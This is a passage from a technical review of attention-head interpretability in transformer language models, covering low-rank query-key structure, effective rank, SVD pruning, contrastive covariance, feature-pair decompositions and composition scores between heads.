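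The weighted components are still not features. Abdali and colleagues caution that they are geometric rather than semantic, and that they mix position with content because they come from rotated keys. They are also perpendicular in the weighted space, so they can blend several features, as singular directions can. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates a feature chosen in advance by comparing prompts that differ in it.

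## How many dimensions heads use in practice

Published figures for how many dimensions a head uses range from about 1 to about 80 out of 128. Heads do differ this much, but some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things and call them all "low rank".

### Four quantities called "low rank"

| Quantity | What the matrix contains | Largest possible value in Llama 3.1 8B |
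|---|---|---|
| Rank of a head's weights | W_Q, W_K or their product, the QK matrix | 128 |
| Spread of a head's queries or keys | One query or key per token, on a sample of text | 128 |
| Rank of the attention pattern | The weights A_ij, with a row per destination and a column per source | The number of tokens |
| Dimension of a layer's output | For each token, the sum of what all 32 heads write | 4,096 |

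A head with low-rank weights doesn't necessarily have a low-rank attention pattern, or vice versa. Suppose two heads both have weights of rank 128, and each reads a text of 1,000 tokens. The first head always attends to the previous token. Each row of its pattern has a single 1, and only the first two rows have it in the same column, so the pattern has rank 999. The second head always attends to the first token, so all 1,000 rows of its pattern are identical and the pattern has rank 1.

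In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) credit Linformer, an earlier transformer design, with showing that attention patterns are low-rank, while their own result is about keys. Both results differ from the bottleneck that Bhojanapalli and colleagues studied, which follows from the size of the weight matrices and holds for any text.

### Effective rank

Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, accounts for the sizes of the singular values. Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives its share p_k. The effective rank is e^H, where H = −Σ p_k ln p_k is the entropy of the shares. If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n.

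The singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of their sum. The entropy of these shares is 1.75 ln 2, or about 1.21, so the effective rank is e^1.21, or about 3.4. But variance is proportional to the squared singular values, 16, 4, 1 and 1, so the first two components account for 20/22, or about 91%, of the variance.

| Measure | Result for 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|
| Rank | 4 |
| Effective rank | 3.4 |
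| Components for 90% of the variance | 2 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 3 |
| Components for 99% of the variance | 4 |

Squaring the singular values in the entropy formula would lower the effective rank from 3.4 to 2.3, which accounts for most of the gap between 3.4 and 2.

Several papers use "effective rank" to mean the number of components needed to reach a given share of the variance. Abdali and colleagues use a default threshold of 99% and cite Roy and Vetterli for the term, although Roy and Vetterli define it differently. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* uses 95%. One can compare effective ranks across papers only after checking how each paper defines the term.

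Neither measure shows whether the model's performance depends on the components. To test that, researchers replace an activation with zeros, restore its components starting with the strongest, and record how much of the increase in loss disappears. If the model's loss is 2.00 normally, 3.00 with zeros and 2.01 with the ten strongest components restored, those ten eliminate 99% of the increase.

### Keys on ordinary text

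Singhania and colleagues ran 11 models on three collections of English text and applied PCA to each head's keys separately. In models with 128 dimensions per head, it took around 80 components on average to reach 90% of the variance. The number was similar across collections, and in most models it was lower in the first layers. In Chinchilla, by contrast, three components held most of the variance, but the prompts used there only required the heads to tell four letters apart.

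*Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) reports a lower number. It finds that both queries and keys in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, typically need 50 to 60 of 128 dimensions to reach 90%, with keys needing slightly fewer. The paper uses an SVD of the stacked vectors. Without centring, a large offset shared by all keys would count as one very strong direction and reduce the number of dimensions needed, so the two results may differ less than they seem to.

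Rotary encoding usually increases the number of dimensions that keys occupy. In most of the models that Singhania and colleagues tested, keys needed more components after the rotation than before it, and *SALS* (2025) found the same in both of its models. If every token had the same key before the rotation, the keys wouldn't vary at all, but after it they would lie on a circle in each of the 64 planes of a 128-dimensional head. Each circle takes two dimensions, so over a long enough text the keys can spread over all 128 dimensions without carrying any information about the tokens. A count of dimensions taken after the rotation therefore includes the effect of position as well as content.

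These counts come from PCA of the keys alone, so they measure how many dimensions the keys vary along. The head may use fewer dimensions to choose between sources.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Some trained heads come close to the extreme case. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* looked for heads that give at least 10% of their attention, on average, to the token a fixed number of places back. It used 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and found such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at distances from 0 (the token itself) to 4.

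For each head, it computed separate SVDs of the queries and keys before the rotation. It reports the share of the total squared length along the strongest direction and the number of directions needed to account for 95% of it. The table shows four of the heads, labeled layer.head. The last column gives the 95% count for the weight matrices.

| Head | Distance | Attention at that distance | Queries: top share, directions for 95% | Keys: top share, directions for 95% | W_Q and W_K: directions for 95% |
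|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 19.0 | 0 | 100% | 0.98, 1 | 0.95, 1 | 81 and 90 of 128 |
| Gemma, 0.7 | 1 | 90% | 0.89, 2 | 0.94, 2 | 122 and 135 of 256 |
| Llama 3, 14.26 | 1 | 52% | 0.97, 1 | 0.79, 23 | 80 and 98 of 128 |
| Gemma, 2.2 | 2 | 13% | 0.80, 52 | 0.88, 23 | 218 and 218 of 256 |

In the Qwen head, the queries are almost multiples of a single vector, and so are the keys, although both weight matrices spread their strength over 80 or more directions. The abstract of *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* describes queries and keys in these heads in general as "almost rank-one", but this is too strong for the last two rows. The paper's more careful claim is that at least one of the two is close to rank one. In each model, the average top share of either the queries or the keys exceeds 0.9 over these heads, and that average is lower over all heads.

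Because the formula for the top share doesn't subtract the mean, a top share of 0.97 for queries mostly means that the queries resemble one another. The remaining 3% could be spread over many dimensions.

If all queries were one vector and all keys another, a model without position encoding would attend equally to every token. With rotary encoding, the score still depends on distance:

score(i, j) = Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l).

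The sum is over the head's planes, and θ_l is the angle by which plane l turns per token. The query and key vectors determine the sizes A_l and offsets φ_l. The head attends to tokens at the distance where the cosines with the largest A_l peak together.

Two tests support this explanation. On prompts of random tokens, Llama head 14.26 still attended to the previous token, and more strongly (70% instead of 52%), so it doesn't need meaningful text. Leaving six of the fast-turning planes unrotated reduced its attention to that token to 8%, while leaving six slow planes unrotated changed almost nothing. In Gemma head 0.7, leaving the fast planes unrotated lowered attention from 90% to 4%. So although these queries and keys are nearly one-dimensional before the rotation, each head needs many of its dimensions to produce a sharp peak at one distance.

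*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* also used the low rank to shrink models. In heads whose inputs used few singular directions of W_Q or W_K, it removed the little-used directions. Removing 6.5% of the query and key parameters in Qwen2.5 barely changed the average LongBench score, which went from 37.80 to 37.84. But the score on code tasks fell from 63.65 to 57.13, and in a similar test on Llama 3 it fell from 49.27 to 35.99. Directions that are little used on average may therefore still matter a lot for one kind of text.

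### Removing unused directions from the QK matrix

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, tested more broadly how many directions heads can do without. They decompose the QK matrix into pairs u_k and v_k with strength σ_k, as in the section on singular directions, and run the model on sample data. For each pair, they measure how much the amount of u_k varies between tokens and how much the amount of v_k does, and compute

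importance = σ_k × √(variance along u_k × variance along v_k).

They then drop the least important pairs until they have removed a chosen share of the head's total importance.

The reasoning is that a direction along which all tokens are alike adds the same number to all of a destination's scores, which the softmax cancels. This is correct if the sources are alike, but not if only the destinations are. Suppose a pair has strength 1, every destination has 2 along u_k, and two sources have 3 and −3 along v_k. The pair adds 6 to one source's score and −6 to the other's, so it strongly favours the same source at every destination. The formula still gives the pair zero importance, because the amount along u_k doesn't vary. It can therefore discard pairs that matter, namely those that make every destination attend more to the same tokens.

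Even so, many heads lost little. The researchers tested RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model with 64 dimensions per head, after it had been trained to answer questions from SQuAD 2.0. They cut pairs only in the last four layers. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

| Importance removed | Average pairs kept per head | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 83.01 |
| 10% | 49 | 83.24 |
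| 20% | 38 | 83.09 |
| 30% | 29 | 82.85 |

On this task, the heads in those layers can do without more than half of their pairs. The same 30% cut did far more damage elsewhere in the model, lowering F1 to 77.06 when applied to the first four layers and to 52.23 when applied to the middle four. MiniLM, a smaller model, scored 55.58 on another question set after a cut in its last three layers and 5.94 after a cut in three others.

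The number of low-importance pairs doesn't show where cutting is safe. In ViT-B, a vision transformer, removing 10% of the importance saved four times as much computation in the first three layers as in the last three, because more pairs fell below the threshold. But the cuts in the first three layers reduced accuracy less, from 81.08% to 77.22%, while those in the last three reduced it to 71.63%. Cutting 10% in all twelve layers reduced it to 47.89%. Low-importance directions may still be used, and small losses in many layers can add up to a large one.

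Ranking pairs by both strength and variance works better than ranking by strength alone. When Sanyal and colleagues ranked the pairs in RoBERTa's middle four layers by σ_k only, they kept about ten more pairs per head, but F1 on the question-answering dataset NewsQA was 20.73, compared with 59.77 with the variances included and 70.81 with no pairs removed. This agrees with the evidence from GPT-2 small that a strong direction can be irrelevant to a task.

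The method has a further problem in models with rotary encoding. Sanyal and colleagues point out that a pair along which all tokens are alike no longer cancels, because the rotation makes its contribution depend on distance. They argue that removing it loses "at most a positional bias". But in a head that attends at a fixed distance, this bias is almost everything the head computes, and one would expect low variance along its main direction. In Llama-2-7B, a 10% cut in layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only from 5.47 to 5.58, so the problem may be small there. The same cut in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11.

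### The output of a whole layer

Whole layers use a much larger share of the residual stream than single heads do. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured what attention layers add to the stream. They collected 10 million vectors each of attention output, MLP output and the residual stream, centred them, and computed each set's effective rank with the entropy formula.

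Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of d_model, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The difference appeared across layers, on several datasets, and in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. These are the results for the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
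| Dimensions that recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

So about 1,600 of the 4,096 dimensions carry nearly everything that later layers need from this attention layer, at least on average over ordinary text. The comparison with the residual stream is inexact, because 99% is a share of the damage done by full removal, and setting the whole residual stream to zero does far more damage than removing one layer's attention output. The remaining 1% is therefore probably a much smaller loss for the attention output, which if anything makes the contrast stronger.

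In Wang and colleagues' measurements of attention outputs, three quarters of the singular values exceed 1% of the largest, so the outputs vary in at least 3,000 dimensions, though much less in some than in others. These measurements don't support the paper's description of the outputs as "confined" to a low-dimensional subspace.

A layer's output can have an effective rank of 60% even though each head can write to only about 3% of the dimensions (128 of 4,096), because the layer adds up the outputs of 32 heads. If the 32 write subspaces were perpendicular and the heads used all their dimensions equally, the layer's output would have an effective rank of 100%. An effective rank of 60% is about 2,460 dimensions, which is 19 times the maximum for one head but well below the maximum for all 32.

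Overlap between the heads' write subspaces can explain the shortfall. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and one head writes along (1, 0) and another along (0.99, 0.14). Together they span the plane. But if their outputs are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the layer's output has a standard deviation of about 1.41 along the direction halfway between the two vectors and only 0.1 perpendicular to it. The effective rank is about 1.3 instead of 2.

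In this example, the narrowing comes from the output matrix. Let z be the stacked results of all the heads in a layer and W_O the layer's full output matrix, with one block of columns per head. For a unit vector e in the stream, the variance of the output along e is

Var(e · W_O z) = |v|² × Var(v · z / |v|), with v = W_O^T e.

The factor |v|² measures how much W_O stretches or shrinks this direction, and the other factor is the variance that comes from the heads' results. Wang and colleagues computed both for the singular directions of the attention output and concluded that W_O compresses the results into fewer dimensions. They suggest overlap between heads as an intuitive explanation for the low rank, but they did not measure it. Correlation between heads' results, for instance because the heads share a computation, would also lower the effective rank, but through z. Groups of four heads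 in Llama 3.1 8B share their values, which could have this effect, but the low rank also occurs in models without such sharing.

The low rank affects sparse autoencoders, networks that interpretability researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Many features are dead, meaning they never become active over 10 million tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found more dead features wherever the activations had a lower effective rank, including in every layer's attention output and the MLP outputs of the last two layers.

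A likely reason is that training usually starts from random directions. If nearly all of the useful variation lies in 39% of the dimensions, a random direction has on average only 39% of its squared length there. Wang and colleagues instead started the features within the span of the data's strongest singular directions. With a million features, this reduced the share of dead ones from 87% to below 1%, but only with an optimizer that doesn't update inactive features. Without that optimizer, the new starting point left more dead features at that size than the existing remedy of adding a term to the training loss, but it reconstructed the activations better.

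The paper calls the low rank "a key cause" of dead features in its conclusion, but says in its discussion that the causal mechanism is unresolved. The experiments with smaller autoencoders favour a causal link. With about 33,000 features, changing only the starting directions removed nearly all the dead ones.

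## Separating the features inside a head's query-key space

Singular vectors and principal components divide a head's query-key space along perpendicular directions, even if the features in it aren't perpendicular, so researchers need a separate definition of a feature to find out which features take up the head's few dimensions. They have used pairs of tokens that match in a chosen property, lists of features learned by another network, and quantities they can label, such as the number of characters in a line.

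### Comparing pairs that match with pairs that don't

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, works with the d_head by d_head matrix q k^T. The entry in row a and column b is coordinate a of the query times coordinate b of the key.

1. Choose a feature, collect query-key pairs that match in it, and average q k^T over them to get C⁺.
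2. Collect pairs that don't match but are otherwise alike, and average again to get C⁻.
3. Compute the contrastive covariance, ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
4. Take the SVD of ΔC. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their total squared size estimates how many dimensions the feature occupies. The left singular vectors give its directions among the queries, and the right ones its directions among the keys.

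Suppose a head's queries and keys each have three coordinates. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, the second is 1 for round and −1 for square, and the third is always 5. To isolate colour, we compare pairs of the same colour with pairs of different colours and let the shapes vary independently. The product of the first coordinates is 1 in every matching pair and −1 in every other pair. The product of the second coordinates averages 0 in both groups, and that of the third is always 25. Products of a query coordinate with a different key coordinate also average 0. So the only nonzero entry of ΔC is a 2 in the top left corner. ΔC therefore has rank 1, and colour lies along the first axis for both queries and keys. The constant third coordinate accounts for most of every score, but its contribution cancels in the subtraction.

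The diagonal entries of q k^T add up to q · k, so the diagonal of ΔC adds up to the difference in average score between matching and non-matching pairs, which here is 26 − 24 = 2.

The subtraction removes only what the two groups share. If red tokens also tended to appear closer together in the text, ΔC would reflect both colour and distance.

### A head with built-in features

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they knew the right answer. Each input has 16 tokens with vectors of 32 numbers. Each token's vector encodes two hidden variables and a label from one of ten classes, and these are added together with noise. A fixed random matrix maps each hidden variable into the 32 dimensions. A final "selector" vector contains the same two hidden variables as one of the tokens, mapped in by different random matrices. A single head has to attend to that token and output its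 label. Each hidden variable has r dimensions. In one version of the task it is a list of r signs, and in the other it is a list of r normally distributed numbers.

Heads with 8 or 16 dimensions learned the task with 99% accuracy, except that the 8-dimensional head reached around 85% on the version with normally distributed numbers. As long as the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered each variable's number of dimensions. For a variable made of three signs, the queries and keys in the recovered subspace formed eight clusters at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of signs. Matching queries and keys fell in the same cluster.

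To test causation, they took the keys of the correct token and another token and swapped only the parts in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both variables moved all the attention to the other token. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less, but this comparison becomes weaker evidence as the two variables take up more of the head's dimensions, because swapping a subspace that spans all of them swaps the whole key.

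When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the method no longer recovered the right numbers. The head had put the variables in superposition. Lee and colleagues saw this by computing how strongly each coordinate of the query's variables interacts with each coordinate of the key's. When the head had enough dimensions and the variables were normally distributed, each coordinate interacted almost only with its own counterpart, but when the head had too few, coordinates of the first variable also interacted with coordinates of the second.

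Even when the head has enough room, the rank of ΔC needs careful interpretation. The coordinates of each variable were independent, and the head matched them one by one, so what the researchers had defined as one three-dimensional feature functioned as three separate features in the head. The rank of ΔC is the number of dimensions in whatever the researcher chose to contrast, whether the head handles that as one feature or several.

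### More features than dimensions

A head can hold many more features than it has dimensions because the softmax can still give most of the attention to the right key when other keys slightly match the query. Suppose each word's key is a random list of 64 signs, and the query for a word equals that word's key. The dot product is then 64 for the right word and typically between −8 and 8 for any other. After division by 8, the right word has a score of 8 and the rest mostly lie between −1 and 1. Among 100 other words, the right one gets about 95% of the attention, and this calculation doesn't limit the vocabulary to 64 words.

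Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, uses such random signs to work out how many relations of the form "this token attends to that one" a layer can store. The total key dimension across the layer's heads must grow roughly as the number of relations divided by d_model, up to logarithmic factors. If the embeddings are in superposition, it is better to split a fixed total among many narrow heads, even when every token has only one target, because each head then stores fewer relations and they interfere less with each other.

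This is compatible with the finding of Amsel and colleagues that narrow heads fail at finding a nearest neighbour. That comparison needs all directions at once, so it can't be divided among heads as a stored list of relations can. Adler's most precise results assume that only the highest score across heads counts, which isn't true of real attention. But the advantage of more heads persisted in experiments with an ordinary softmax, and in a full transformer layer trained on GPT-2's token embeddings.

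How often heads in trained language models use superposition is unknown. Lee and colleagues raise the question without answering it.

### Categories, order and identity in Llama

Lee and colleagues then applied contrastive covariance to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some of its heads act as filters. Given a list of items and a request for the fruits, these heads attend to the fruits. The researchers wrote 2,000 prompts with such lists, chose the three heads that filtered most strongly, and compared the keys of items in the requested category with the keys of other items. The query always came from the last token.

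For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), ΔC had rank 1. This says less about the head than it seems to. Among prompts that ask for fruits, if the query doesn't depend on which fruits are in the list, then

ΔC = (average query) × (average key of a fruit − average key of another item)^T,

and a column times a row always has rank 1. A category could occupy several dimensions inside the head and still give this result.

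The five directions are more informative together. In the subspace they span, queries for a category align with the keys of its members, apart from an offset between queries and keys. When the researchers swapped two keys' components in this subspace, attention moved from, say, a fruit to an animal, and far more of it moved than when they swapped components in a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention stayed where it was, so the head must also use other features.

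Each prompt in a second set lists nine items in boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and ends with a question about where one of them is. A head can find the right box by order, if its query encodes that the jam came second, or by identity, if its query encodes that the item is jam. Lee and colleagues studied nine heads that attend to the right box at least 30% of the time and used a different contrast for each mechanism.

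| Feature | Matching key | Non-matching key | Usual rank of ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The box at the requested item's place in the list | Boxes at other places | 2 or 3 |
| Identity | The box of the requested item | The same box in a copy of the prompt where another item replaces it | 9 or 10 |

The ranks here are not fixed in advance. Nine places in a list could take up to eight dimensions, but these heads use two or three. The rank for identity is suspiciously close to the number of items, but it levels off when the researchers add more. The label "order" is less certain. Later items also appear later in the prompt, so the contrast can't separate an item's place in the list from its position in the text.

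Swapping either the order part or the identity part of two keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. Lee and colleagues tested the order subspace on requested items they hadn't used to find it, so the subspace isn't specific to one item. In the Llama heads, about 11 to 13 of 128 dimensions therefore account for most of the choice between boxes, at least on prompts of this form. Lee and colleagues also ran the same interventions on Qwen 3 4B.

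Order appears in the first few principal components of the queries and keys, but PCA doesn't show how many components encode order or where identity is encoded.

### Splitting one score

With a subspace for each feature, one can calculate how much each contributes to a particular attention score. The score is linear in the query, so Lee and colleagues divide the query into three parts. Let P_order and P_identity be the perpendicular projections onto the two subspaces of query space. Then

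q_order = P_order q,
q_identity = P_identity (q − q_order),
q_rest = q − q_order − q_identity.

The dot products of the query's three parts with a key add up to the full dot product. In an example plotted for one head, the identity part contributes more than the order part, though it also has more dimensions, and a sizeable remainder belongs to neither. The plot also shows errors that the final attention weights could hide, since the order part favours one wrong box and the identity part favours another.

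When the subspaces overlap, the result depends on which projection comes first. Suppose the order feature lies along (1, 0) and the identity feature lies along (0.6, 0.8), while the query is (2, 1) and the key is (1, 1).

| | Order | Identity | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order first | 2 | 1.12 | −0.12 | 3 |
| Identity first | 0.8 | 2.8 | −0.6 | 3 |

Lee and colleagues take out order first because it has fewer dimensions. The choice is reasonable, but in this example it raises order's share from 0.8 to 2.

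The split also depends on how the dimensions inside the head are mixed. Replacing q by M q and k by M^−T k turns ΔC into M ΔC M^−1. The exact rank and the sum of the diagonal stay the same, but the singular values can change, and so can the number of them needed to reach 99%. Perpendicular query directions may also stop being perpendicular, which changes the projections. Rotary encoding restricts M, but even in a Llama head, the three parts are a rough breakdown, not an exact measurement. A large remainder that is the same for every box cancels in the softmax, so one should compare the parts between boxes rather than read them from a single box.

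### Writing a score as a sum over feature pairs

A different approach starts with a list of features and expands both tokens in it. If the destination is x_i = Σ_m a_m f_m and the source is x_j = Σ_n b_n f_n, where the f's are directions in the residual stream and the a's and b's are amounts, then

q_i · k_j = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_m^T W_Q^T W_K f_n).

Each term pairs one feature at the destination with one at the source. The features don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the head has dimensions.

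*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this directly on the queries and keys of GPT-2 small, for the sentence about Mary and John. It describes each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object, the subject, and which name comes first. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average query (or key) over all prompts where that is true, minus the overall average. Each query or key is then approximately the overall average plus three features, so the attention score is approximately a short sum of dot products between these terms.

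In name mover 10.0, most of these products are close to zero, except those between the same attribute in the query and the key. The subject's name in the query lowers the score of "John", as expected from a signal to avoid that name. But the indirect object's name in the query also lowers the score of "Mary", so the head effectively relies on position to tell the two names apart. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 also copy the remaining name, but they don't show this effect for "Mary".

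Three attributes are enough for these sentences because researchers wrote them from templates. For ordinary text, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025) take the features from sparse autoencoders, one trained on the residual stream at each layer of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The sum also includes an error term for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and a term for the bias. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the feature labels in the largest ones.

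One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads that carry "Sue" forward, two kinds of feature pairs contribute most to the attention score. Features for "Mary" at the destination match features for "the token after Mary" at the source, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match on both sides. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt", contribute little, so the heads make at least two separate comparisons.

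A pair of features can also lower a score. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that the pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the score in one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, and lowers it in another, the discordance heads. "Red" and "banana" do the opposite. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of this. The concordance and discordance heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. In support, the eigenvalues of the QK matrix, which can be computed without a list of features, tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads.

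To test this, they reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. In a similar test on a prompt about Aunt Sally, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. But they had to change 3–10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many if they kept the other heads' attention fixed. This suggests that later heads otherwise make up for the loss.

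When the task is to give the opposite of "small", some heads turn features for "small" into features for "large", and "opposite" features at the destination help direct their attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar mechanism that turns "large" into "small", in a model whose attention uses few connections. In that model, features related to "opposite" also help explain why a head attends where it does.

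The method takes a lot of compute to train and a lot of work to interpret. It needs an autoencoder for every layer, and if 100 features are active in each of two tokens, their score has 10,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues describe it as somewhat brute force. The terms also explain only the score between two tokens, while attention depends on the scores of all the other tokens too. They have no automatic way to find the terms that keep a head from attending elsewhere. In a multiple-choice question, they traced the answer to "correct answer" features on the right option, but error terms hid much of where those features came from.

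A more serious problem is that the learned list may lack a feature the head uses. Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the queries of head 10.0, which contain the names of both the subject and the indirect object. Removing either name changes the difference between their logits by about 0.5, so both matter about equally. Yet the autoencoders learned features for individual indirect objects and hardly any for individual subjects, over a wide range of settings. The indirect-object features are slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, more subject features appeared.

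### Features that lie on a curve

A list of separate features is also an awkward way to describe a quantity such as length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters are in the current line, how long earlier lines were, and whether the next word still fits.

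Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, for counts from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these 150 averages, which lie along a twisting curve. An autoencoder-like dictionary describes the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. When they replaced the activations' component in the six-dimensional subspace with the component for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line.

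Certain heads, which they call boundary heads, then compare the current count with the width of the line. The query comes from the current token and the key from the last line break, where the model stores the width. A simplified version on a circle shows how such a head could work. Let the model store a count i as the point at angle θi and a width w as the point at angle θw. If the head turns the count by a further angle θε before comparing, the score is proportional to

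cos(θ(i + ε − w)),

which is highest when w − i = ε, that is, with ε characters left, whatever the width. If the model stored each quantity along a single line instead, the score would be proportional to i × w. This product grows with both numbers and has no peak at the end of the line.

If 150 counts were spread evenly around a circle, neighbours would be 2.4 degrees apart and the cosine between their vectors would be 0.999, so the head could barely distinguish them. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more, which separates nearby counts without making the vectors longer.

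To check for this rotation in the weights, Gurnee and colleagues trained linear classifiers ("probes") for every count and every width, then compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, each count's direction is most similar to the direction for the same width, but the cosine is at most about 0.25. When the directions are multiplied by a boundary head's W_Q and W_K, the cosine reaches almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

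One boundary head can't separate all the distances that matter, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Several heads with different offsets can do so when their outputs are added together. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, while the sum follows a curve in two dimensions. Measured attention shows that each head responds most at a different distance from the end of the line of text, as predicted from the weights. The heads that Dunefsky and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1 70B, which compare the lengths of strings, appear to work in much the same way.

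### What each method must be told in advance

Contrastive covariance needs no training, but it finds only the features that somebody thought to test. The other methods move this requirement elsewhere.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of the QK matrix | Only the weights | Features that aren't perpendicular |
| Contrastive covariance (Lee and colleagues) | A feature, and pairs that differ in nothing else | Every feature not on the list of tests |
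| Averages per attribute (Makelov and colleagues) | All attributes that matter in the task | Attributes left out of the description |
| Learned features (Kamath and colleagues) | Autoencoders for each layer, and labels for their features | Features the autoencoder didn't learn, and curves that it cuts into pieces |
| Labelled curve (Gurnee and colleagues) | A quantity with a known value at every token | Anything without such a value |

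The SVD would be the most attractive choice if its directions matched features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in a toy model, features and singular vectors both shift during training until they line up. When a single pair of features is present, a single pair of singular vectors accounts for most of the difference in score. The toy model has ten singular vectors, so the result doesn't show what happens in a head that stores more features than it has dimensions. Lee and colleagues see decomposition without human labels as the natural next step, but expect it to be difficult when features have different ranks or components have the same visible effect.

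For now, the methods work best in sequence. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions but made no progress, because they didn't know that the model stores the width only at line breaks, or that the count and the width were separate quantities. They found out what to label from the learned features, but then needed artificial texts with known line widths to work out what those features meant. They saw the curve and its rotation only after that.

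## Overlap between the weights of different heads

The features in a head's queries and keys often come from an earlier head, and the two heads' weights show whether such a connection is possible.

### Query, key and value composition

Suppose head 1 comes before head 2. Head 1 adds W_O¹ r to the residual stream, and head 2 multiplies the stream by W_Q², W_K² and W_V². Three products therefore determine what head 2 receives directly from head 1: W_Q² W_O¹, W_K² W_O¹ and W_V² W_O¹. In GPT-2 small, each is a 64-by-64 matrix. If W_Q² W_O¹ is zero, the whole write subspace of head 1 lies in the null space of W_Q², so head 1 can't change head 2's queries unless an MLP or another head in between transforms its output. That null space has 704 dimensions, enough for eleven separate 64-dimensional write subspaces.

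Elhage and colleagues call the three kinds of connection query, key and value composition. Query and key composition change where head 2 attends, while value composition changes what it moves. With value composition, the pair acts like a single head whose attention pattern is A²A¹ and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. In the indirect-object circuit, query composition links head 7.9 to head 9.9, and value composition links head 3.0 to head 7.9.

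The standard example of key composition is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. In the text "A B … A", it attends from the second A to B and copies B to the output. For this to work, the key at B must encode which token came before B, and B's own embedding doesn't contain that information. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies it by copying information about A into the residual stream at B. The induction head reads this information into its key at B, and the query from the second A matches that key.

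### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of a connection with the composition score,

score = ‖W² W¹‖ / (‖W²‖ ‖W¹‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W¹ is the OV matrix of the earlier head. W² is the later head's OV matrix for value composition, its QK matrix for key composition, and the transpose of its QK matrix for query composition.

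For example, in a residual stream with four dimensions, suppose the OV matrix of head 1 has a single nonzero entry, a 3 in row 1 and column 2. The head then reads coordinate 2 and writes three times its value to coordinate 1. If the QK matrix of head 2 also has a single nonzero entry, a 2 in row 4 and column 1, its keys read coordinate 1. The product of the QK and OV matrices has a 6 in row 4 and column 2, and the key composition score is 6/(2 × 3) = 1. If we move head 2's entry to column 3, its keys read coordinate 3, where head 1 writes nothing, so the product and the score are both zero. In general, the score of two rank-one matrices is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the write direction and the read direction. An angle of 60 degrees gives a score of 0.5, regardless of the scale of either matrix.

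Scores for whole heads are harder to interpret. If two heads of rank 64 have the same write and read subspace and all their singular values are equal, the score is only 1/√64, or 0.125. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/768 of its squared length along any given read direction, so two random heads score about 1/√768, or 0.036, rather than zero. A raw score of 0.04 may therefore be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes before they looked for connections.

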